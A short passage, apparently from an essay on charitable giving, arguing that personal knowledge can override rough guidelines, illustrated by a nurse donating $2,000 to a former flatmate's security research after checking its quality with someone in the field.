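The boundaries are rough, and personal knowledge can override them. For example, a nurse with $2,000 to give might have a former flatmate who needs that amount to finish a promising piece of security research. Paying for that work may be a better opportunity than a fund could offer, provided the nurse has asked someone in the field whether the research is good.
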